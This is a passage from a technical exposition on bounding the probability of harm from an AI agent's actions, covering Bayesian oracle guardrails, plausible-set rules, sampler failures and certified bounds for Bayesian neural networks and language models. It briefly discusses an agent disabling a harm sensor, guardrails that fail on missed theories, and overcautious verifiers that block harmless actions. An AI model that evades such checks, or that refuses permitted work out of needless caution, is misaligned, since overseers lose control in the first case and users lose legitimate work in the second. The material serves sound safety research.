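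The prior covers every theory the posterior does, because the posterior can't give any probability to a theory that the prior excludes. A verifier could therefore draw from the prior and use the weights to correct for the data. By Chatterjee and Diaconis's formula, the number of draws needed grows exponentially with the information the data supply. In the slot-machine experiment, which starts with 1,024 equally likely theories, the data can supply at most ten bits, so about 1,000 draws would be enough to represent the posterior. With 40 bits, the verifier would need about 10¹² draws.

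### Sequential Monte Carlo and the total score

Sequential Monte Carlo avoids this exponential growth in computation by introducing the data in stages. It starts with theories drawn from the prior. At each stage it reweights them by how well they fit the next portion of data, copies those with high weights, discards the others, and changes each one that remains by a few random steps of Markov chain Monte Carlo. A neural network can propose these changes, and the weights then correct for the network's errors.

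Some theorems guarantee a given accuracy with a finite population. They typically assume a limit on the weights at each stage and a limit on how slowly the random steps spread through the space of theories. The second assumption is strong. Suppose the harmful theories have a prior probability of one in a million and the data raise this to 0.001. A population of 10,000 contains none of them at the start in 99% of runs. If the random steps rarely cross from harmless theories to harmful ones, the later stages have no harmful theories to copy. A proof that the steps cross often enough must account for every region of P, including regions nobody has found.

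The method gives a positive, unbiased estimate of the total score Z, so the estimate exceeds 2Z with probability at most 1/2. If the verifier makes seven independent runs and takes the lowest estimate, that estimate exceeds 2Z with probability at most 1/128. Half of that lowest estimate is therefore a lower bound on Z with more than 99% confidence, however badly the random steps work.

Bounding the missed mass from above requires an upper bound on Z. If the theories the sampler covers have a total score S, the missed mass is 1 − S/Z, which could be arbitrarily close to 1 if Z could be arbitrarily large. No similar argument gives an upper bound on Z, because runs that miss a region underestimate Z, and nearly all runs may miss it.

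### A limit on how much q underweights a theory

A lower bound on Z is enough for a different kind of guarantee. Suppose someone proves that no theory's posterior probability is more than C times the probability q gives it. Then every term in the sum for μ is at most C times the corresponding term for μ_q, and

μ ≤ C · μ_q

This bound tolerates large errors as long as q does not understate any probability by more than a factor of C. With C = 2, the total variation distance between P and q could be as large as one half, and the verifier would still only need to show that μ_q is at most 0.5 in a million, which takes 9.2 million harmless draws. The bound based on total variation required the two distributions to agree to within less than one in a million.

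The ratio P(τ | D)/q(τ) equals score(τ)/q(τ) divided by Z. We can easily compute score(τ)/q(τ) for any given theory, and sequential Monte Carlo gives a lower bound on Z. The remaining step is to find the largest value of score(τ)/q(τ) over all theories. If |ln(Ẑ · q(τ)/score(τ))| is at most 0.1 for every theory, then C is at most exp(0.2), or about 1.22. Hu and colleagues report that other researchers have derived guarantees on total variation from this kind of limit on the training error.

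Ordinary training can reach an error of 0.1 for the theories a network often sees, but reaching it for every theory is difficult. In the two-mode case, score(τ)/q(τ) is 999 on every draw. Its largest value, 10¹², occurs at the theory that the network never draws.

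## Averaging over theories versus the worst plausible theory

A verifier that knew average harm μ exactly, with no sampling error and no amortization error, would still lack an upper bound on true harm. Write τ* for the correct theory and h(τ) for the harm probability under theory τ. The correct theory supplies one of the terms that add up to μ. Since no term is negative, the sum is at least as large as that one:

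μ ≥ P(τ* | D) · h(τ*)

Dividing by the posterior of the correct theory gives a limit on true harm:

h(τ*) ≤ μ / P(τ* | D)

In the waterworks example, further data lowered the posterior of theory C to one in a million and the average harm probability to 0.3 in a million. If theory A is correct, with its posterior of 0.9, the true harm probability is at most 0.34 in a million. If C is correct, the limit is 0.31, and the harm probability under C is 0.2. The limit is useful only if the correct theory has a substantial posterior, and the verifier can't look up that posterior without knowing which theory is correct.

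Bengio and colleagues address whether to average over theories or use the worst plausible one in their paper on a Bayesian oracle, published at the 2025 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence. They prove separate results for independent data and for data of any kind.

### Independent data and the cautious theory

The easier case assumes that the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution. There may be infinitely many theories, as long as they can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Each must predict a different distribution of observations, and the correct theory must be among them and have a positive prior. Its posterior then approaches 1 with probability 1, by a theorem Joseph Doob proved in 1949, so from some number of observations N onward, no other theory has a higher posterior.

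Bengio and colleagues use this to bound true harm through a "cautious" theory τ̃, the one with the largest product of posterior and harm probability. After N observations,

P(τ* | D) · h(τ̃) ≥ P(τ̃ | D) · h(τ̃) ≥ P(τ* | D) · h(τ*)

The first inequality holds because τ* has the highest posterior, and the second because τ̃ has the largest product. Dividing both ends by P(τ* | D) gives h(τ*) ≤ h(τ̃), so the cautious theory's harm probability is an upper bound on the true harm probability.

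In the waterworks example, C is still the cautious theory after its posterior falls to one in a million, because its posterior times its harm probability of 0.2 is still twice the same product for B. The verifier therefore uses C's harm probability and blocks the switch, which averaging over the theories would have allowed.

The guarantee's weakness is that N depends on the unknown theory and on the particular observations. The theorem establishes only that N exists, so the guarantee is convergent, and a verifier cannot rely on it at the time it has to decide. The relative entropy between the correct theory and a rival gives some idea of the speed of convergence. It is the average amount by which each observation raises the logarithm of the ratio of their posterior weights. A correct theory that starts with a thousandth of its rival's weight needs to gain 6.9 nats to draw level. That takes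 about 690 observations at 0.01 nats per observation, and 6.9 million at a millionth of a nat.

If two theories disagree only about an action nobody has tried, more data won't change their relative probability as long as nobody tries it. The theorem excludes such pairs by requiring every theory to predict a different distribution. But these pairs matter most for verification, since A and C may agree about everything that happened before the switch. The independence assumption is also unrealistic for an agent, whose observations depend on its earlier actions.

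### How far the posterior of the correct theory can fall

The second set of results holds without assuming independence or distinct theories. It shows that the posterior of the correct theory rarely falls far below its prior, but not that the posterior rises.

The proof tracks W = 1/P(τ* | D), the reciprocal of the correct theory's posterior probability. If the correct theory and one rival each have posterior 1/2, then W = 2. Suppose the correct theory gives an alarm tomorrow a probability of 1/10, and the rival gives it 1/2. If the alarm sounds, the correct theory's posterior drops to 1/6 and W rises to 6. If it doesn't, the posterior rises to 9/14 and W falls to 14/9. The true probability of an alarm is 1/10, so the expected value of W tomorrow is 0.1 × 6 + 0.9 × 14/9 = 2, the same as today.

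This holds in general. By Bayes' rule, an observation z multiplies W by the probability of z averaged over all theories, divided by the probability of z under τ*. The expected value weights each z by its probability under τ*, which cancels the denominator and leaves the averaged probability. The averaged probabilities sum to at most 1 over the possible observations, so W is a supermartingale, a quantity whose expected next value is never above its present one.

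Ville's inequality says that a non-negative supermartingale has a chance of at most 1/λ of ever reaching λ times its starting value. Bengio and colleagues explain this with a share price. If a share had more than a 1% chance of rising a hundredfold, an investor could buy it, wait for that rise and make money on average, which is impossible with a price that never rises in expectation. For the posterior, it follows that with probability at least 1 − δ,

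P(τ* | D) ≥ δ · P(τ*) at all times

Combining this with the limit on true harm gives

h(τ*) ≤ μ / (δ · P(τ*))

If average harm is exactly one in a million, δ = 0.01 and the correct theory has a prior of 0.001, the guaranteed bound on true harm is 10⁻⁶ / 10⁻⁵ = 0.1. To lower this bound to one in a million, the verifier would have to show that average harm is at most 10⁻¹¹, which takes 4.6 × 10¹¹ harmless draws from a perfect sampler.

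A more careful proof would not close this gap, because Bengio and colleagues construct a case in which the posterior falls that far. The case has two theories. The first observation can be an event that has probability δ under the correct theory and probability 1 under its rival, and from then on the two make identical predictions. With the numbers above, the event has a 1% chance of occurring. If it occurs, the posterior of the correct theory drops to about 1 in 100,000, and no later observation can restore it. If the correct theory gives the action a harm probability of 0.1 and the rival gives it zero, the average harm probability is then one in a million, while the true probability is 0.1.

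The paper states a version of the bound that replaces μ with the largest single product of posterior and harm probability. This version is never looser, because one term can't exceed the sum, but it has the same divisor. Bengio and colleagues point out that the divisor can push the bound far above 1, where it doesn't constrain the harm probability.

### The set of plausible theories

Their stronger result avoids the divisor by discarding implausible theories and taking the highest harm probability among the rest. The rule for discarding theories comes from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). Theories are ranked by posterior, and a theory is kept if its posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of all theories ranked at or above it. The designer chooses α between 0 and 1. With α = 1, only the top theory is kept, and smaller values keep more.

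If α is below δ · P(τ*), the correct theory stays in the set at all times with probability at least 1 − δ. This is because, with that probability, its posterior never falls below δ · P(τ*), which is above α. The combined posterior in the rule is at most 1, so any theory with a posterior of at least α is included in the set. Whenever the correct theory is in the set, the maximum over the set is at least the true harm probability. One δ covers every moment and every action because the bound can fail only if the data cause the correct theory to drop out of the set.

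The set is finite for any α above 0. If α is 1 in 100,000 and the top theory has a posterior of 0.9, the set has at most about 10,500 members.

The table applies each rule to the waterworks, with δ = 0.01, a prior of 0.001 on the correct theory, and α just under 1 in 100,000.

| Rule | Original posterior | After C falls to one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Average harm | 0.002 | 0.3 in a million |
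| Average divided by δ · P(τ*) | above 1 | 0.03 |
| Largest product divided by δ · P(τ*) | above 1 | 0.02 |
| Harm under the cautious theory | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Maximum over the plausible set | 0.2 | 1 in a million |

In the last column, C has dropped out of the plausible set, B sets the maximum, and the verifier allows the switch. If C is correct, the probability of data this misleading is at most 1 in 1,000 if C's prior was 0.001, but could be as high as 1 in 10 if its prior was 0.00001. In the second case, the 1% that the verifier relied on doesn't apply to C.

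Taking the maximum over plausible theories has a clear advantage over averaging when data can't distinguish between two readings of the word "harm". Bengio and colleagues compare a theory in which H means that harm occurred with one in which H means that a sensor recorded harm. While the sensor works, both theories make the same predictions, so the ratio of their posteriors stays equal to the ratio of their priors. If the second theory takes 20 fewer bits to describe, the first has a weight of about 0.95 in a million. Suppose an agent then proposes an action that is certain to cause harm and disables the sensor. The average probability of harm is under the limit, so a verifier that uses the average allows the action. A verifier that uses the maximum blocks it if α is below the first theory's weight, because the plausible set then contains both theories.

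Other researchers have since used the same rule for causal graphs. *CIVeX* (2026) describes a verifier for language-model agents that perform operations such as restarting a service. The verifier runs an operation only if a lower confidence bound on the benefit is non-negative under every candidate graph. The method in *When Should Semantic Priors Enter Partially-Identified Causal Discovery?* (2026) acts only if the benefit is positive under every graph it has retained. Both methods' guarantees fail if the true graph is missing from the candidates.

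Both papers also state that they bound the joint probability of acting and doing harm, not the probability of harm given that the verifier has allowed the action. The difference matters when the verifier is strict. For example, if it allows 2% of proposals and the joint probability is 1%, half of the actions it allows may be harmful.

### Searching for a maximum

To apply the plausible-set rule, a verifier has to find the worst theory in the set, and sampling is badly suited to this. Each theory it finds in the set gives a lower bound on the maximum harm probability, so a search that stops early reports a number that is either too low or exactly right. A sample mean can err in either direction. To bound the maximum from above, the verifier needs a method such as branch and bound, which covers the theories it hasn't examined.

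With a perfect sampler and enough draws, the verifier can still get a confidence bound. By the zero-hit formula, about ln(1/δ)/w draws include a theory of posterior w with probability 1 − δ. Suppose the correct theory has a prior of 0.001 and δ = 0.01. Its posterior is then at least 1 in 100,000 with 99% probability, and if it is, 460,000 draws include the theory with 99% probability. The highest harm probability among those draws is therefore at or above the true harm probability with at least 98% probability, allowing 1% for data that push the correct theory's posterior below 1 in 100,000 and 1% for draws that miss the theory.

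That is a tenth of the draws needed to bound average harm, and the result applies to true harm. But the 2% chance of failure is far above the threshold. Cutting each of the two chances to one in a million takes about 14 billion draws. If the correct theory is among those a trained sampler misses, no number of draws will produce it.

The prior of 0.001 was also generous. Under a prior of 2 to the power −L, a theory that takes 100 bits to describe (about 12 characters of text) has a prior of about 8 × 10⁻³¹. With δ = 0.01, its posterior can fall to 8 × 10⁻³³ under the theorem. Finding it would then take 5.8 × 10³² draws, or about 18 quadrillion years at a billion draws per second.

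Bengio and colleagues suggest training a sampler to favour the theories that matter and lowering its "temperature", which raises the target probabilities to a power and concentrates the draws on the largest. In the waterworks example, after further data, a sampler that drew theories in proportion to posterior times harm would pick C 65% of the time. Squaring the products raises this to 80%. This can greatly speed up the search when it works, but the estimate still approaches the maximum from below, and sharpening the target does not help a network find a mode it has missed. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that approximating the plausible set, by amortization or by Monte Carlo methods, is much harder than approximating the posterior.

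### The price of a small α

A set large enough to include a complicated true theory also includes many theories that falsely predict harm. Suppose the correct theory takes 100 bits to write and the data favour it so strongly that its posterior is close to 1. For any untried action, a variant of this theory makes the same predictions except that the action ends in disaster. The existing data fit both theories equally well. If the exception takes k extra bits to write, the variant has 2⁻ᵏ times the weight of the correct theory. With α at 8 × 10⁻³³, the set includes every variant with k up to 106. In a compact language, 106 bits, or about 13 characters of text, is plausibly enough to single out a great many actions, and the verifier would block all of them.

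Bengio and colleagues list this overcaution as an open problem. They note that some simple theories may continue to predict harm from harmless actions no matter how much data is collected, and they suggest learning from a mentor who demonstrates safe behaviour.

Cohen and colleagues studied a program that imitates such a mentor. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any plausible model gives to the mentor taking it, and with the remaining probability it hands the decision back to the mentor. In a simulated travel agency with about half a million candidate models and α = 10⁻¹⁴, the program asked for help on about 490 of 32,768 steps, and no client left in any of 20 runs. The general theorem gives a far less encouraging limit on how much the program asks over its lifetime. With α set suitably low, the limit grows with the fourth power of 1/P(τ*), which is 2⁴⁰⁰ for a 100-bit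 truth.

### The exploding slot machine

The slot-machine experiment in the Bayesian oracle paper shows the same trade-off on a small scale. Each of the machine's ten arms has ten yes-or-no features visible to the agent. A hidden list determines which features pay, and an arm's reward is its number of paying features plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. An explosion occurs when a reward exceeds a limit, set at roughly the average reward of the best arm. The agent starts by treating all 1,024 possible lists as equally likely, updates these probabilities after every pull, and tends to choose arms with high expected rewards. An episode lasts at most 25 pulls and also ends if the guardrail rejects every arm.

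Bengio and colleagues ran 10,000 episodes to compare four guardrails. The first averaged over theories, and the second, a "cheating" guardrail, knew the true harm. The third used the cautious theory, although the agent's data were not independent. The fourth used the maximum over the set of plausible theories.

With α close to 0, the plausible-set guardrail rejected almost every arm, so there were few explosions and little reward, even when the harm threshold was loose. With α close to 1, it rarely rejected an arm and explosions were frequent. The added risk increased reward up to a point, but at a harm threshold of 0.1 and high α, early explosions began to reduce the reward. At intermediate values of α, the guardrail did about as well as averaging, sometimes slightly better or worse. The cautious-theory guardrail behaved like the plausible-set guardrail with a low α.

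A separate test measured how often the maximum over the set was above true harm. The agent picked arms at random, and there were no rejections or explosions. The theorem guarantees a frequency of at least 1 − α/P(τ*), which here is 1 − 1,024α. This bound is above zero only if α is below about 0.001, and it reaches 99% only if α is below about 0.00001. For larger values of α, the measured frequency was well above the guarantee.

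When an arm's true harm probability was 0.5, a guardrail with a large α usually underestimated it. The good overall frequency is less reassuring than it looks because it came from less dangerous arms, where an overestimate protects nobody.

With so few theories, the posterior and the maximum can both be computed exactly. Bengio calls these toy settings for that reason in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*. The correct list is also among the candidates by construction, and its prior is known to be 1/1,024. The experiment therefore tests the rule for combining theories, but not the effects of a neural sampler, an incomplete search or a wrong prior.

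### Is the correct theory on the list?

Every result in this section assumes that the correct theory has a positive prior, a condition known as realizability. Without it, the posterior may never settle. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a fair coin and two incorrect theories about it. If the theories are that the coin lands heads 70% of the time and 30% of the time, the posterior favours the first by about 2,000 to 1 when heads lead by nine, and the second by as much when tails lead by nine. Both leads keep recurring forever, so at almost any moment the verifier would see a posterior that is confident in a false theory.

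*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a post that the forum LessWrong automatically rejected under its rule against AI-written text, argues at length that the guarantee is circular. To establish realizability, someone would have to check that the list contains a theory that describes the world accurately wherever harm is at stake. For a system that acts in open-ended domains, that check is the safety problem itself. The post's origin gives it no authority, but its argument still has to be answered, and Cohen and colleagues had already conceded that realizability is infeasible in many contexts.

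The best reply is in the later Scientist AI paper, where Bengio and colleagues again assume that a correct model exists. They allow theories of any length in natural language, mathematics and computer code, with a prior that favours short ones. Every known scientific model can be written in this form, by the Church–Turing thesis that a computer program can carry out any effective calculation. The correct theory has a positive prior as long as it can be expressed this way, even if nobody has found or checked it.

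This largely answers the charge of circularity about realizability, but the circularity returns when a designer chooses α, the number the verifier needs. To choose it, the designer must know that the prior of the correct theory is at least some value, and therefore that its description is at most some length. The sure way to establish this is to write the theory down. Cohen and colleagues say that they can offer no general guidance on estimating the prior. A designer who plays safe by allowing a million bits gets an α of less than 2 to the power −1,000,000, which makes the search hopeless and causes the verifier to block nearly everything.

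*Confidence Estimation via Sequential Likelihood Mixing* (Kirschner, Krause and colleagues, 2025) does without the number by keeping every theory whose posterior is at least δ times its prior. The same supermartingale argument shows that the correct theory stays in this set with probability at least 1 − δ, and *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement* (2020) contains a proof based on the same ratio. But theories that fit the data equally well have the same ratio of posterior to prior, however long their descriptions. If the set contains any theory, it therefore also contains a twin that fits the data equally well but in which the proposed action is a disaster, so the maximum harm probability over the set is 1.

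Kirschner and colleagues also show that the set of plausible theories doesn't require an exact posterior. Before each observation, the verifier may predict it with any distribution over theories, including a batch of draws from a neural sampler. The verifier then keeps the theories that give the whole dataset a probability of at least δ times the product of those predictions. A poor sampler makes this set larger but doesn't weaken the guarantee that it contains the correct theory. Each prediction has to precede its observation, so a network already trained on the full dataset can't be used to make the predictions. The method keeps amortization error from invalidating the set, but finding the worst theory in it is as hard as before.

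The 100-bit calculation is a worst case, and data will usually improve on it. Cohen and colleagues point out that if half of the theories make a confident wrong prediction at each step, the weight of the correct one nearly doubles each time. A hundred such observations would make up for 100 bits. But observations can't separate the correct theory from theories that have predicted everything equally well, so its posterior eventually depends on how many more bits it needs than the simplest of those. If describing the lead in the pipes takes 20 extra bits, theory C keeps a posterior of about one in a million, and a perfect sampler needs 4.8 million draws to have a 99% chance of finding it. At 40 extra bits, it needs 5 trillion.

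## Bounds computed without sampling

A theory that no draw has produced adds nothing to a Monte Carlo estimate, so the estimate in effect treats it as safe. A certified method treats it as harmful, as the falling total in the earlier waterworks example did, but it works with whole regions of theories instead of single ones. If the regions R₁ to Rₙ do not overlap, and no theory in Rᵢ gives the action a harm probability above hᵢ, then

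μ ≤ Σ P(Rᵢ) · hᵢ + (1 − Σ P(Rᵢ))

The final term is the unexamined probability. The formula has no failure chance δ.

If a verifier proves that regions holding 97% of the posterior contain only harmless theories, the average probability of harm is at most 3%, which is 30,000 times the limit of one in a million. To certify that limit, the proofs must cover at least 99.9999% of the posterior, even if harm is impossible in every region they cover.

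For each region, the verifier needs an upper bound on harm and the region's posterior mass. Most existing methods prove the bound but use an approximation for the mass.

### Boxes of weights in Bayesian neural networks

Methods for computing bounds without sampling are most developed for Bayesian neural networks, which have a probability distribution over their weights instead of fixed values. Each setting of the weights is a complete network with its own predictions, so it can be treated as a theory. *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues, 2020) bounds the probability that a network drawn from this distribution gives an acceptable output for every input in a given range.

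The algorithm picks a value for each weight and lets it vary within an interval around that value, which defines a box of networks. Interval arithmetic then bounds the outputs of every network in the box over a given range of inputs. Suppose a neuron has an input between 0.9 and 1.1, a weight between 1.8 and 2.2, and a bias between −0.1 and 0.1. The product of input and weight lies between 1.62 and 2.42, so the neuron's total lies between 1.52 and 2.52. The activation function turns this into another interval, which becomes an input to the next layer. If the final interval lies inside the safe range, every network in the box is safe for every input in the given range.

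The mass of the box is easy to compute if the weights are independent and normally distributed. If the weight in the example has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.1, its interval holds 95.4% of the probability. If the bias interval also extends two standard deviations each way, the two together hold 91.1%. The algorithm tries thousands of boxes, merges those that overlap, and adds up the masses of the safe ones. It chooses the centres of the boxes at random. An unlucky choice lowers the total, but the bound stays valid.

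In the main test, a network with 512 hidden neurons advised aircraft on avoiding collisions. For four safety properties, Wicker and colleagues certified between 97.01% and 99.99% of the posterior, in runs that took from 26 seconds to 12 minutes. Replacing the intervals with straight-line bounds gave slightly better results but took about five times as long. Even the best result leaves about 1 in 10,000 of the posterior unexamined, which is 100 times the limit.

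These figures need caution because Batten, Hosseini and Lomuscio (2024), in *Tight Verification of Probabilistic Robustness in Bayesian Neural Networks*, found an error in the released code that affected the computed safety probabilities. They corrected the error and reran the method on image classifiers. Across six handwritten-digit classifiers from the 2020 work, the average certified share of the posterior ranged from 0% to 72%. Their corrected results do not include the collision-avoidance network, so its figures remain unconfirmed.

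Batten and colleagues also improved the method by enlarging each box until the safety check fails, and by stretching it further in directions that seem safe based on the network's gradient. For a digit classifier with 128 hidden neurons, this raised the average certified share from 26% to 58%. Their best average for any network was 74%.

Much of the difficulty comes from the number of weights. An interval of three standard deviations each way holds 99.7% of the probability for one weight, but a box of such intervals for 1,000 independent weights holds only about 7%. To hold 99.9999%, the box must extend about 6.1 standard deviations each way. This makes each interval about twice as wide, and the safety proof has to hold for every combination of weights in the box. Interval arithmetic also becomes less accurate as the box widens, because it allows the same neuron to have a high value in one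 part of the calculation and a low value in another.

A later paper, *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Patane and colleagues, 2023), bounds the average output over the posterior, which is the same kind of quantity as average harm. It uses the formula at the start of this section, with the largest possible output in place of certain harm. It also computes lower bounds on this average, and certified upper and lower bounds on the original kind of safety probability.

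| Task | Network | Average time per case | Certified result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 40 networks with 125 hidden neurons each | 0.5 seconds | Over 98% of the posterior is safe in 74% of 1.8 million situations |
| Two kinds of traffic sign | 471,000 parameters | 34 seconds | 54% of 250 images are classified correctly despite small changes to the pixels |

For the collision-avoidance networks with normally distributed weights, the gap between the upper and lower bounds on the average output was typically about 0.08 and never below about 0.035. The lower bound can't be negative, so every upper bound was at least about 0.035, which is 35,000 times the limit of one in a million.

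### A sound bound on an approximate posterior

The normal distribution that makes the masses easy to compute only approximates the posterior. Variational inference fits it by reducing a divergence between the two, so it is an example of the distribution q from the discussion of amortization error. The certified number is a sound upper bound on average harm under q. If the posterior has a second mode that q misses, the boxes can cover 99.9999% of q and none of that mode. The verifier still has to add the total variation distance between P and q to the certified number.

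Wicker and colleagues also apply their method to posteriors from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo. The posterior is then represented by a finite list of sampled weight settings. Each box shrinks to a single point, and the boxes can cover the entire list, leaving no probability unexamined. The result is proven for the list, but it is a Monte Carlo estimate for the true posterior.

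Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks*, sample networks and use existing verification software to check whether each one passes over the whole range of inputs. By the Chernoff formula they use, 292 networks are enough to estimate the share that fail to within 0.075, with at most a 0.075 chance (δ) of a larger error. Showing that at most one in a million fail, with δ = 0.01, would require checking 4.6 million networks without finding a failure. The certified method removes δ, but error in the approximate posterior affects both methods.

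### Learned dynamics over many steps

A world model usually has to predict a sequence of events. *Certification of Iterative Predictions in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues, 2021) uses a Bayesian neural network to predict how a simulated robot will move, and computes a lower bound on the probability that the robot reaches a goal without entering an unsafe state.

They divide the possible states into cells and work backwards from the last step. A cell inside the goal has the value 1. One step earlier, a cell's value is the probability mass of the weight boxes that are certain to send the robot from anywhere in that cell into the goal, reduced slightly to allow for noise. At still earlier steps, reaching a cell with value v counts as a success with probability v. Weights outside the boxes count as failures at every step, so the lost probability accumulates.

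In three tasks, the certified probability of success averaged 0.44, 0.79 and 0.67, while simulations succeeded at rates of 0.74, 1.00 and 1.00. After Wicker and colleagues trained the controllers to improve the bound, the certified values rose to 0.96, 0.86 and 0.97. The best result therefore still allows a failure probability of up to about 3%. Part of this arises because the experiments counted only noise within a range that holds 99% of the probability in each dimension, so no state outside the goal can have a certified failure probability below 1%.

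The number of cells is another limit. Dividing each of 25 dimensions into ten parts would give 10²⁵ cells. For a simulated car with 25 dimensions, Wicker and colleagues studied only a single step and did not divide the dimensions that did not affect safety. *Probabilistic Reach-Avoid for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) also works backwards over a divided state space.

The 2021 model can understate average harm because its equations average over the weights afresh at each step, as if each step drew a new theory. Suppose theory C has a posterior of 0.01 and is the only theory that predicts harm, which takes three steps in a row under C. The harm probability is 0.01 if one theory holds throughout, but 0.01³, or one in a million, if each step draws a new theory. To bound average harm, a verifier would have to follow each box of weights through the whole sequence.

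### Supermartingale certificates

A supermartingale certificate can bound the probability of harm over an unlimited number of steps. It is a non-negative function V of the state that is at least 1 in every unsafe state and whose expected value at the next step is never more than its current value. By Ville's inequality, the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most the value of V at the starting state.

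Suppose the disinfectant level in the waterworks moves one unit towards an unsafe level with probability 1/5 each hour and one unit away with probability 4/5. If d is the number of units that remain, V = 4⁻ᵈ is a certificate. Its expected value an hour later is

(1/5) · 4⁻⁽ᵈ⁻¹⁾ + (4/5) · 4⁻⁽ᵈ⁺¹⁾ = 4⁻ᵈ · (0.8 + 0.2) = 4⁻ᵈ

From a starting point ten units away, the probability of ever reaching the unsafe level is at most 4⁻¹⁰, or about 0.95 in a million. This bound is within the limit, and computing it requires no sampling.

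The same function works for every theory in which the chance of moving towards danger is at most 1/5 at every level, so it gives one harm ceiling for that whole region of theories, as the formula at the start of this section requires. Theories outside the region can have a much higher probability of harm. If the chance is 1/4, the probability of reaching the unsafe level from ten units away is 3⁻¹⁰, or about 17 in a million. The verifier still has to show that such theories have little posterior probability.

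For complicated dynamics, researchers train a neural network to serve as V and then try to prove that it satisfies the conditions in every state. In *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, Delgrange (2026) writes that such neural certificates, like shields, depend on strong assumptions. Existing methods either need an accurate explicit model of whatever matters for safety, need fully known and differentiable dynamics, or do not scale to large problems.

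### Bounds on the posterior of a probabilistic program

A verifier can avoid the approximation q by bounding the posterior directly from the prior and the likelihood. Probabilistic programs are a natural setting for this because their random choices define a prior and they score each run by how well it accounts for the data. *Guaranteed Bounds for Posterior Inference in Universal Probabilistic Programming* (2022) concerns bounds of this kind for these programs.

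One way to get a guaranteed bound is to run the program on intervals instead of single values. Each combination of intervals is a region R with a known prior mass. Interval arithmetic then gives a lower bound L(R) and an upper bound U(R) on the region's total score. If L(rest) is the sum of the lower bounds for all other regions, then

P(R | D) ≤ U(R) / (U(R) + L(rest))

In the earlier two-mode example, the harmless mode has a score of 999 and the harmful mode has a score of 1. Suppose interval arithmetic places the first score between 990 and 1,010 and the second between 0.9 and 1.2. The harmful mode's posterior probability must then lie between 0.00089 and 0.00121. These bounds prove that the neural sampler's estimate of 10⁻¹² was wrong, even though the sampler's training loss was close to zero.

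The upper bounds also add up to an upper bound on the total score Z, which sequential Monte Carlo could not provide. But the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of random choices, so ten choices with ten intervals each give 10 billion regions. A program with loops may make an unlimited number of choices, so the analysis has to stop after some number of them and put an upper bound on the score of all longer runs.

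### Branch and bound over theories

Branch and bound reduces the number of regions by splitting only those that matter. *BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) applies it to a fixed neural network with a random input, to decide whether the output is acceptable with at least a given probability. The algorithm keeps a lower and an upper bound on the probability for each branch. It repeatedly splits the branch with the widest gap between these bounds, according to whether the input to one hidden neuron is negative.

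The split tightens the bounds because the networks use the ReLU activation function, which returns zero for a negative input and leaves other inputs unchanged, so the neuron is linear within each new branch. Wang and Tsiotras prove that the method is sound and that it certifies every true statement of this kind. They report that it outperforms earlier methods on inputs with a moderate or large number of dimensions. In the worst case, though, 100 hidden neurons could require 2¹⁰⁰ branches. For some input distributions, the algorithm may also need Monte Carlo sampling to estimate the probability of a branch, which reintroduces δ.

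A verifier would apply the method to average harm by replacing the random input with a random theory. In the waterworks example, suppose again that further data has lowered theory C's posterior to one in a million and raised theory B's to just under 0.1. The bound is then 1 before any split.

| Step | Bound on average harm |
|---|---|
| Prove that theories without a reaction give at most 1 in 100 million | 0.1 |
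| Prove that theories in which only the coating reacts give at most 1 in a million | 1.1 in a million |
| Prove that theories in which lead dissolves give at most 1 in 5 | 0.3 in a million |

After the second step, the verifier has covered 99.9999% of the posterior but still has to block the switch, because it counts the remaining millionth as certain harm. After the third step, it can allow the switch, although the true probability of harm is still 1 in 5 if C is correct.

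The table takes the posterior masses as known. In practice the verifier can compute scores, and the scores of the theories it has examined add up to a lower bound S on the total. A set of theories with prior mass u, none of which gives the data a likelihood above ℓ, therefore has a posterior of at most uℓ/S. Suppose the best theory found so far has a prior of 0.001 and assigns probability 1/2 to each of 100 yes-or-no observations. Its score, the prior times the likelihood, is about 8 × 10⁻³⁴. If S is this score and the only available limit on the other likelihoods is ℓ = 1, the unexamined theories must have a prior mass below 8 × 10⁻⁴⁰ for the bound to put their posterior below one in a million.

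The verifier therefore needs proofs that no unexamined theory fits the data much better than the theories it has found. If theories can be programs of any length, as Bengio wants, and their running time is also unlimited, no algorithm can supply such proofs in general. Running more programs for longer improves the lower bound on the total score, but a program that is still running may yet predict the data perfectly, and no algorithm can always decide whether it will. So a certificate of this kind requires a restricted language in which every theory produces its predictions within a known time, and its guarantee depends on the correct theory being expressible in that language.

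### The tree of a language model's answers

The probabilities are easier to obtain for a language model answering a fixed prompt. Its possible answers form a tree in which each branch adds one token, and the model gives the exact probability of every branch. Nazeri and colleagues search this tree for harmful answers and add up their probabilities. They define every continuation of a harmful text as harmful, so when the search finds a harmful opening, it can count the probability of all answers that start with it. The model's internal activations guide the search. If they guide it poorly, the total is smaller but still a valid lower bound.

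With a budget of 1,000 tokens, the non-zero lower bounds ranged from 4 × 10⁻³⁴ to 1.3 × 10⁻⁶. Each experiment took about an hour on one H100 GPU, including all its settings. The highest bound came from asking a 3-billion-parameter Llama model about robbing a bank. That bound proves that the model exceeds a limit of 10⁻⁶, so a verifier could block the model without allowing for sampling error. With the same budget, plain sampling found no harmful answer and gave a Clopper–Pearson upper bound of 10%.

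The lower bound is specific to the prompt, the test for harm, the maximum length of 128 tokens and the sampling settings. Reducing the temperature from 0.4 to 0.2, which shifts probability towards the most likely tokens, lowered the bound for the bank question from 1.3 in a million to less than one in a billion.

A matching upper bound would be 1 minus the probability of the branches that contain no harm. This is much harder to compute because any later token might make an answer with a harmless opening harmful, so the search has to follow each answer to its end. Suppose that at each of 128 steps a model gives one token a probability of 0.9 and a single alternative a probability of 0.1. The most likely answer then has a probability of only 1.4 in a million, and about 7 × 10²⁹ complete answers are needed to cover 99.9999% of the total probability. The alternative is to prove that all continuations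 of a harmless opening are harmless, which requires reasoning about how the model responds to every possible continuation.

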